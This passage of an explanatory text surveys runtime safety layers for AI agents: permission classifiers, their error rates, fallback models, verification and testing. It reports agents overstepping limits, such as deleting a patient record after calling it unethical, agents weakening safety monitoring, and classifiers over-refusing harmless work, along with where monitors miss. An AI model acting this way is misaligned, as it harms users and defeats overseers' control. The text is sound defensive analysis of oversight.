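The basic arrangement is the same as in a Simplex architecture, with the gate as the decision module. The gate should judge the agent by its actions, as with a car. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven language models four tasks involving files. When asked to delete a patient's record "just for fun", one agent replied that this was unethical and illegal, but then read the patient database several times and wrote code to remove the record. On a harmless task, an agent calculated an average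 correctly and then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns.

The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the study is weak evidence of how often current agents fail in these ways. Yu and colleagues also designed a layer that compares an agent's stated intentions with its actions and stops repeated calls. The layer caught the recorded failures and raised no false alarms on the harmless task. But they tested it only on recordings, so they couldn't see what an agent would do after an override.

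Most of the mathematics doesn't carry over to language-model agents. The car's layer had a formula for stopping distance, and a shield has a model of everything its surroundings might do. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that nobody has such a model for the environments where language-model agents work.

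Whether a command is harmful may also depend on what words mean. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free up disk space and finds a nearly full backup volume. It deletes the contents of a folder called "active", taking the name to mean backups in progress, but the folder holds the database's only active restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so a check of syntax and permissions would let it through.

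Stopping is also a less reliable fallback. If an agent stops halfway through converting a database to a new format, other programs may be unable to read half the records. But a gate usually has more time to decide than a car's safety layer. The car keeps moving toward the wall while its layer calculates, whereas a database change can usually be delayed for a few seconds, or even an hour.

### Comparing the fallbacks

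| Fallback | Works best when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action | The agent can find a safer way to finish | Stopping leaves the task half done |
| Ask a person | Requests are rare and the person knows the context | Requests are constant or nobody is available |
| Undo the action | A working copy of the old state exists | Data have leaked or an email has gone out |
| Use a sandbox, an isolated environment | The task needs no outside access | The task has to change the real system |
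| Hand the request to a weaker model | Only the stronger model could do the harm | The weaker model could do the same damage |

Handing over to a weaker model makes sense for a request that could help someone design a dangerous virus, because the weaker model can offer less help. The handover would do little to protect a database, because almost any model can delete one.

Sandboxes prevent many kinds of damage but take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes safeguards for the company's coding agent, notes that each new capability needs configuring and that network access breaks the isolation. Undoing changes often takes less work. Claude Code can edit files inside a project without a safety check because programmers can review the edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions.

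#### Approval fatigue

Asking a person is less safe than it sounds, because people who see many harmless requests stop reading them closely, a problem called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That could just mean that most commands are safe, so Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous ones.

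In one experiment, 1,053 professional testers took part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers rejected about 17 percent of the commands shown early in a session and about 5 percent of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

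Adding the human check to the automated one would have helped little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which would have raised the share of commands caught to 89.6 percent. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and an engineer responsible for a real database might be more careful.

People do pay attention to some requests. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission prompts. Asking users about a few important decisions may therefore get better answers than asking about every command. Asking too often can also lead users to turn the prompts off, just as false pull-ups can lead pilots to switch off the system that makes them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off.

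### A gate for a database task

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a customer database, and the agent proposes to delete a table called "orders_old". A gate could handle the proposal in these steps:

1. **Work out what the command does.** If the agent has put the deletion inside a script, the gate checks the script's contents.
2. **Classify its reversibility.** Nobody can restore a deleted table without a backup.
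3. **Classify its authority.** The user asked for tidying but didn't mention this table, so permission is unclear.
4. **Check the fixed rules.** For example, the agent must never send customer data outside the company or alter its backups.
5. **Estimate the risk.** The gate considers how likely it is that something still uses the table, and what losing it would cost.
6. **Allow, ask or block.** If the gate blocks the command, it gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something safer.

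Most proposals don't need all six steps:

| Proposed action | Reversible? | Authorized? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count duplicate customers | Nothing changes | Yes | Allow |
| Move duplicates to an archive table | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Delete "orders_old" | Only with a backup | Unclear | Estimate the risk |
| Post sample records on a public site | No | No | Block under a fixed rule |

For "orders_old", suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a program still needs the table, and losing it would then cost 100,000. Asking a person costs 5. Making a backup, and restoring it if necessary, costs 20 on average, and one backup in 100 fails. Leaving aside the cost of wrongly refusing a harmless deletion, the expected costs are:

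| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow the deletion | 2,000 |
| Ask someone who catches 13.6% of bad requests | 1,733 |
| Ask someone who catches 90% of bad requests | 205 |
| Require a backup, then allow the deletion | 40 |

The gate should therefore block the command and tell the agent to make a backup first. The 2 percent is a guess, but the decision hardly depends on it, because requiring a backup has a lower expected loss than allowing the deletion whenever the chance of needing the table is above about 1 in 5,000.

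The backup and the gate's rules and records have to be stored where the agent can't delete them. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring, which is a good reason to keep the whole safety layer out of the agent's reach.

### Permission classifiers

Claude Code's *auto mode*, which Anthropic described in March 2026, replaces most permission prompts with a similar gate. Read-only tools and edits inside the project skip the main check. A language model, the *permission classifier*, judges most other actions against more than twenty rules about what to block.

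The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. The classifier also performed worse in tests when it received the extra text. But without it, the classifier sometimes lacks useful facts, such as where the agent found the name of a job it is trying to cancel.

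A fast first stage gives only a yes or a no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Stages used | Harmless real actions blocked (of 10,000) | Dangerous real actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
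| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets additional dangerous actions through. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, it prevents about 810 false alarms per 10,000 actions and misses about one additional dangerous action. The second stage is worthwhile if that missed action does less harm than 810 false alarms, which is plausible for a personal project but much less so for a hospital's database.

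The 52 dangerous actions came from sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

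After a block, the agent keeps working and looks for a safer approach. If each false alarm ended the session instead, a session with 200 harmless actions would have a 55 percent chance of ending early. But continuing also gives the agent more chances to get a dangerous action through, so auto mode hands control to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If each dangerous action has an independent 17 percent chance of passing, an agent that proposes three in a row still has a 43 percent chance of getting at least one through.

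#### A harder test and later changes

An outside test produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an experiment that placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it wasn't. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the unauthorized actions and blocked 19.8 percent of the authorized ones. Some kinds of actions skip the classifier. Among the unauthorized actions the classifier was supposed to check, it missed 70.3 percent.

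Anthropic measured its miss rate on dangerous actions from real work, while the outside test concentrated on cases where permission was hard to judge. A vague request to tidy a database resembles the outside test's cases, so the miss rate for such requests may be higher than 17 percent.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier to check whether code is going to a public or a private destination, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The classifier is never supposed to approve sending data outside, even if the user asks. On synthetic tests designed to find its weaknesses, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

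In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several types of subscription. One piece of evidence came from sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

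### Handing requests to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

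A useful fallback lets the designer intervene at a lower probability of harm. Suppose a refusal loses the user 10 units of value, and an answer from a weaker model loses 1. If neither fallback can cause harm, the threshold c/H is one-tenth as high with the weaker model. The designer can then accept more false alarms to catch more dangerous requests.

Anthropic used this freedom to build in a large *safety margin*, meaning that the classifiers deliberately flag some requests that are probably harmless. It has since adjusted them several times:

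| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 30 | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging |
| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing |
| September 1 | New cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the June change flagged harmless requests more often. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions so that people could use the model for other work without waiting for a better classifier. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. Fable now usually answers questions about symptoms or lab results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design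 go to Claude Opus 5.

A monitor can intervene less often without becoming more accurate. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, part of the September reduction came from allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier rules had blocked. Anthropic found in testing that the new biology classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but its announcement gives no miss rate. The reductions are therefore good evidence that unnecessary interventions fell, but weak evidence about how often the safety layer fails to intervene when it should.

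The false alarms drew complaints. SC Media quotes a security researcher who said the launch version rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another researcher said asking it to write secure code triggered the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents the September release's adjusted safety interventions as part of an effort to address customers' concerns.

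*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a related system for Claude Opus 5, in which a small monitor reads the model's internal activity on every request and sends suspicious cases to a second model. The check covers files, search results and connected tools, so content the user didn't write can also trigger a fallback. An agent might therefore switch models partway through a task because of one document it opened.

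#### Overrides that users couldn't detect

At first, Anthropic handled requests differently when someone seemed to be using Fable to develop an advanced language model, making the system's answers less effective without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and said it would make these safeguards visible. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's statement that flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8".

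Hiding an override makes false alarms harder to correct, because users can't report an intervention they don't know about. They may also trust a deliberately weakened answer or waste time trying to improve it. With a visible fallback, they can at least rephrase the request or use another tool.

#### Checking conversations afterwards

Anthropic also looks for misuse that its gates have missed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, this flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any harm that both missed. The assessment also comes too late to block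 the response, but it can alert a human reviewer and help improve the gates.

### What researchers can prove about a gate

A gate can formally guarantee that an agent obeys a precise rule, such as "check the customer's identity before issuing a refund". Bensalem and colleagues review several systems that enforce written rules while an agent is running:

| System | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
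| Agent-C | A logic solver enforces rules about the order of actions | Perfect compliance on retail and airline tasks |
| AgentSpec | Engineers write triggers, conditions and responses | Prevented over 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents |
| ShieldAgent | Software extracts rules from policy documents | 90.1% recall of rules |
| Pro2Guard | A learned model estimates the risk of a violation | Statistical guarantee on the estimate's accuracy |

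The percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which system is best. Only Agent-C's result is based on a logical check of every relevant action, and that check covers only the rules someone has written. For example, an agent that checks the customer's identity can still refund the wrong amount if no rule covers the amount.

He and Yu separate what can be proved from what has to be tested. Their gate for changes to cloud systems sends each proposal to a panel of language models with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. The models can read the relevant data but can't change anything. The gate carries out a change only if it has enough valid, digitally signed votes, and some members can veto it. Engineers can formally check that no change gets through without the required votes, but they can only measure whether the panel votes wisely.

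On 500 scenarios involving servers, databases and access permissions, the panel reduced the rate of unsafe approvals from 18.5 percent with a single model to 0.3 percent. It added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on risk.

A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three models each approve 18.5 percent of unsafe changes and their errors are independent, all three approve only 0.6 percent of them, but if they always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 18.5 percent. He and Yu therefore require a mix of model families and roles. However, their safety results exclude ambiguous scenarios, and unclear permission caused most of the misses Anthropic examined.

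#### The argument for three layers

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. They give the example of a care robot that has to visit three rooms and bring water if anyone needs it:

- A *user layer* checks the plan against the instructions and policies before the robot observes its surroundings. It would reject a plan that left out the water.
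- An *operational layer* checks the current situation. It would block a visit to a room where a medical procedure was under way.
- A *functional layer* monitors the robot's movements while it acts.

In the database example, a user layer would check whether "tidy up" includes deleting a table, and an operational layer would check whether any program still uses it. A functional layer would do less when the action is a single command, but it could stop a long operation that was changing more records than expected.

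The guarantee is a bound on probability. If the three layers succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all of them succeed is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If each layer is 99 percent reliable, the bound is 97 percent, even if the layers' failures are related. At 90 percent each, the bound is 70 percent, and at 60 percent each, it falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

The formula is proven, but engineers have to estimate the probabilities from the agent's past behavior. Bensalem and colleagues list this estimation as an open problem, because the steps in an agent's record aren't independent samples and conditions change after deployment. They also accept that a single component could contain all three stages. Their argument therefore supports checking at three different times more strongly than it supports building three separate programs.

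#### Judging industrial advice

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to language models that advise the operators of industrial plants. A model might correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor but recommend a response based on a faulty flow sensor. The benchmark therefore judges the proposed action separately from the diagnosis.

Each proposal has to pass five tests, covering the completeness of the record, the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, the authority to act, and the physical consequences. A proposal that fails one test receives no score, rather than an average of 80 percent, because good evidence can't make up for a dangerous action. The record also has to include how reversible the action is and how to recover if it goes wrong.

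A model can have one of three levels of authority: it can give advice only, propose limited actions for a person to approve, or propose actions within a fixed operating range. Its authority can shrink when a sensor becomes unreliable, but the model can't expand it by judging an action necessary. Checking further, waiting and alerting a person all count as valid answers, so a model doesn't have to recommend an intervention to pass.

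The first release covers a chemical reactor and a distillation column. Its checks give the same result each time they run on the same record, but they depend on rules and simulations that people wrote for each plant. Misra and colleagues don't treat passing the checks as proof of safety or as permission to let a model control a plant.

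## Testing the oversight layer before relying on it

A faulty safety layer can go unnoticed for a long time, because it makes no difference until the agent does something dangerous. Engineers therefore need to test it before anyone depends on it, roughly in this order:

1. Verify the decision logic.
2. Check the model and sensors that the logic relies on.
3. Inject faults and dangerous commands.
4. Run the layer so that it records its decisions but doesn't act on them.
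5. Put it into use in stages.

No single check is enough, because the brakes may be weaker than the designer assumed in the proof, and testing the brakes won't find a mistake in the logic.

### Verifying the decision logic

Engineers could add a second layer to check the first, but then something would have to check the second. Hobbs and colleagues note that advocates of Simplex instead keep the switching logic simple enough to verify. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, present NASA's method for doing this with computer-checked proofs. It reduces the safety of a Simplex system to three claims:

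- At the start, the system is safe, and either the monitor's test passes or the fallback could take over successfully.
- While the agent is in control, the system stays safe, and if the monitor's test fails, the fallback can still take over successfully.
- Once the fallback has taken over, it keeps the system safe.

Slagel and colleagues proved that a system is always safe if all three claims hold for it, so engineers only have to prove those claims for their own machine. The agent can be any program that obeys stated limits, such as a top speed.

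In one example, a drone must stay inside a circular airspace. The agent flies it within a smaller circle. If the drone leaves that circle, the fallback turns it around and flies it back to the center. The ring between the two circles must be at least τV + 2R wide, where τ is the longest time between checks, V is the top speed and R is the largest turning radius. With checks every half second, a top speed of 13 meters per second and a turning radius of 20 meters, the ring must be at least 46.5 meters wide.

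A proof is only useful if the software implements the right formula. In another of the paper's examples, one drone follows another. Suppose both fly at 4 to 10 meters per second, the follower brakes at 2 m/s², and the monitor checks once a second. In the worst case, the gap shrinks by 6 meters before the next check and 9 more during braking, so the follower needs 15 meters beyond the minimum separation. The formula printed in the paper gives only 8. The version in the proof files may differ, but a programmer who copied the printed one would build an unsafe monitor. Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial also prints two switching rules backwards, which puts the fallback in control well inside the safe set and the agent in control near the edge.

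Comparing the finished monitor with an independently written one can catch such mistakes. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) did this with records of simulated medical evacuations. The independent program covered part of the rules, and for those it flagged five of the six moments at which the original monitor had reported a violation, and no others. The comparison also exposed an error in the researchers' data export. It can still miss a rule that is wrong for the real machine, because both programs may apply the same wrong rule.

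### Checking the model and the sensors

To check the car's assumed braking deceleration of 1, engineers would measure stopping distances on wet and dry tracks, with new and worn brakes and with light and heavy loads. The formula should then use a deceleration no higher than the lowest one calculated from those distances.

A sensor error can mislead both the agent and the monitor, which is called a *common-cause failure*. Suppose both use a distance sensor that reads 3.5 units too far. When the car is at d = 4.5 and moving at 4, the sensor reads 8, and the monitor's test passes because both sides equal 16. But the car needs 8 units to stop and has only 4.5.

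Faults that affect both the agent and the monitor can cancel most of the benefit of having a separate monitor. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous choice once in 1,000 decisions, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those choices. If the errors are independent, a dangerous choice gets through once in a million decisions. If 5 percent of the agent's dangerous choices come from a fault that also makes the monitor miss them, one gets through about every 20,000 decisions. Improving the monitor's software would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the shared fault. A mistaken model has the same effect if engineers use it both to train the agent and to design the monitor. Tests in a simulator built on that model won't reveal the mistake.

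*Integrity monitoring* checks whether the layer's own inputs and parts are working. Three common checks are:

- **Range:** ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an aviation standard known as F3269, gives the example of a compass heading, which must be between 0 and 360 degrees.
- **Heartbeat:** Each component regularly signals that it is running, and a missing signal counts as a failure.
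- **Consistency:** If the car is moving at 4, its distance to the wall should fall by 2 in half a second. A frozen sensor fails this check.

The faulty distance sensor passes all three checks because its readings are plausible, arrive on time and fall at the right rate. The layer needs a measurement from a different kind of sensor to detect the error. MCAS used a single sensor, so it had no other reading to compare.

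Engineers also have to decide what happens when a check fails. The F-16's ground-collision system doesn't start a recovery, which leaves the pilot in control. A driverless car needs a fallback that works without the failed sensor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends keeping critical protection on the machine so it still works if remote monitoring fails.

### Injecting faults

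Real dangers are usually too rare for engineers to test a monitor thoroughly, so they create artificial ones. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) changes one detail of real events, for example by removing a required reply or making an action half a second late. The researchers then know what the monitor should report.

For the car, engineers could freeze the distance sensor, delay the monitor's output, weaken the brakes or replace the agent's command with full throttle. They should record whether the layer detected the fault, how long it took and whether the fallback worked. Some tests should be close to the limit. Zheng and colleagues propose using tests around known failures and safety boundaries to set the thresholds at which a monitor acts.

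Fault injection tests a monitor only against failures that someone thought of. It can show that the monitor detects a frozen sensor, but the sensor may fail in some other way.

### Recording without acting

Next, the layer can run alongside the agent in ordinary use and record when it would have intervened. Another safeguard, such as a trained driver, has to protect the system in the meantime. This stage is good for measuring false alarms because ordinary use contains many harmless decisions.

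Replaying old records through a monitor can also show how often it catches attacks and how often it flags harmless runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay in which general-purpose monitors for language-model agents flagged about 70 percent of successful attacks in one test set, but also 29.3 percent of harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, these monitors would raise more than 400 false alarms for each attack they caught.

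Recorded alarms can exaggerate how often the layer would take over. If the car speeds toward the wall for three seconds and the layer checks ten times a second, the log may contain 30 alarms even though one override would have ended the danger. The air traffic control researchers therefore count repeated alerts about one situation as a single detection. The log also can't show how the agent would respond to an override.

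### What the measures can hide

Several measures help engineers judge a layer, but each can be misleading by itself:

| Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Share of dangers missed | Dangers that nobody recorded or thought to test |
| Share of harmless choices overridden | How few alarms are real when danger is rare |
| Time under override | Whether the overrides were necessary |
| Average size of corrections | One violent correction among thousands of tiny ones |
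| Size of the safe set | Whether the set is correct |

A larger safe set normally makes a layer more permissive, but overestimating the brakes also enlarges the calculated safe set and makes the layer more dangerous. Time under override is most useful for comparing two layers guarding the same agent. Hobbs and colleagues also suggest measuring whether a layer acts only near the limit, as the F-16's designers did with their 1.5-second criterion.

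A low number of overrides can mean that the agent is good or that the monitor is blind. Suppose two systems each make 10,000 decisions, with no false alarms:

| | Dangerous choices | Share caught | Overrides | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, good monitor | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Poor agent, blind monitor | 90 | 10% | 9 | 81 |

Both systems recorded nine overrides. To tell them apart, engineers can inject 100 known dangers into each. The good monitor should catch about 90 and the nearly blind one about 10. Dividing nine by the share caught gives an estimate of how many dangerous choices each agent made, which is about 10 for the agent with the good monitor and 90 for the other. This assumes that the injected dangers are about as hard to detect as the real ones.

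A separate sensor can also record the car's margin, 2d − v². If the margin stays large, the agent probably doesn't need many overrides. If it often falls below zero without an override, the monitor is missing dangers. A rising override count is worth investigating even if nothing has gone wrong, because *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists frequent filter activation among the signs of shrinking safety margins.

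### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5 percent. That gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or about 3/p.

This formula gives the earlier figure of about 30,000 trials for a rate of 1 in 10,000. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

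Testing alone cannot practically show that a system has a very low failure rate. Commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a probability of one in a billion, which Hobbs and colleagues express per flight hour. Demonstrating that rate would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years with one aircraft.

Testing the agent and the layer separately can take far fewer trials than testing them together. If the agent makes no dangerous choice in 3,000 trials, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it makes one less than once in 1,000 trials. If the layer stops all 300 injected dangers, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. They can then be at least 90 percent confident that the whole system fails less than once in 100,000 trials. Testing the whole system to the same standard would take about 230,000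 trials. Separate testing works only if the injected dangers resemble the ones the agent will cause, including any that also mislead the monitor.

Independent trials are also hard to get. If a car makes 30,000 decisions on 100 trips, decisions on the same trip share the same weather, tires and sensor faults, so together they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials.

Test results can also stop applying when the learning agent is updated. Suppose the agent never drove faster than 3 during 30,000 trials, and an update makes it drive at 4. If the speed sensor becomes unreliable above 3.5, the old trials could not have revealed the problem. An update gate might approve the new policy on its average performance without testing the monitor at the new speed. Engineers should therefore compare the situations the updated agent meets with those in the old tests, and test the layer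 again where they differ.

### Deploying in stages

Limits on speed, area or the number of machines reduce the harm from problems that testing missed. A study commissioned by NASA, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), describes such a plan for electric air taxis. The aircraft would carry advanced automatic landing software and simpler controls that need a skilled pilot. At first, only highly trained pilots would fly, and the safety layer would switch to the simpler controls if the advanced software approached a safety limit. The company would use data from these flights to improve the software and could later seek certification for pilots with less training.

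Highly trained pilots make the early flights safer but less representative, because an expert may correct a small problem that a novice might leave to the layer. The company would need new evidence about the layer before less experienced pilots depended on it.

### What aviation requires

ASTM, a standards organization, wrote F3269 mainly for drones. The 2021 edition replaced one from 2017 and is still in ASTM's 2026 collection. It requires designers to:

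- work out where the layer has *coverage*, and use the system only there
- measure the effect of every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery
- set a threshold that triggers the fallback early enough to keep the system within safe bounds
- check all incoming data for consistency
- detect and handle failures of the layer's own components.

Coverage means that a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can deal with it. If the car's monitor works at speeds up to 6, but engineers have verified the brakes only up to 5, the layer covers speeds only up to 5. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, 2021), a paper by people who worked on the standard's new edition, explains that designers must fill any gap with another monitor or fallback, or forbid operation there. The layer also needs the level of assurance that the function it guards would have needed without it.

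The standard recommends but does not require setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing chattering. A layer that interrupts far too often could therefore meet every requirement.

Peterson and colleagues compared this approach with conventional certification by counting the tasks each would require for the air taxi. The conventional approach needed 880 software tasks and the safety layer needed 848, a reduction of less than 4 percent. At a higher level of assurance, the counts were 1,024 and 983. The 110 tasks at the aircraft and system level didn't change.

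The larger reduction in tasks comes from updates, because engineers can revise the advanced software without verifying the layer again. In a hypothetical update, the number of tasks fell by up to a factor of seven. That would matter a great deal for an agent that changes often, but the study counted tasks, not hours of work. Peterson and colleagues also found that defining the safety boundaries would take substantial effort, and recommended more research on how to validate them.

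### When a safety layer is the wrong tool

An oversight layer adds cost, components that can fail and software that attackers can target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against one if a simple controller can do the job or if engineers can fully verify the main controller. For example, if Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot normally drove on routes like their square-cornered track, using only the fallback would be simpler. A layer may also be unnecessary if failure would do little harm.

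Even where failure would do serious harm, a safety layer is unsuitable if no fallback works or if the monitor can't detect the danger in time. Engineers then have to restrict where the agent operates or make the agent itself safe enough. A layer also can't make up for a badly designed agent, and ASTM tells designers not to use one for that purpose. If the agent constantly needs intervention, the fallback will be in control much of the time, and any danger the monitor misses can become an accident.
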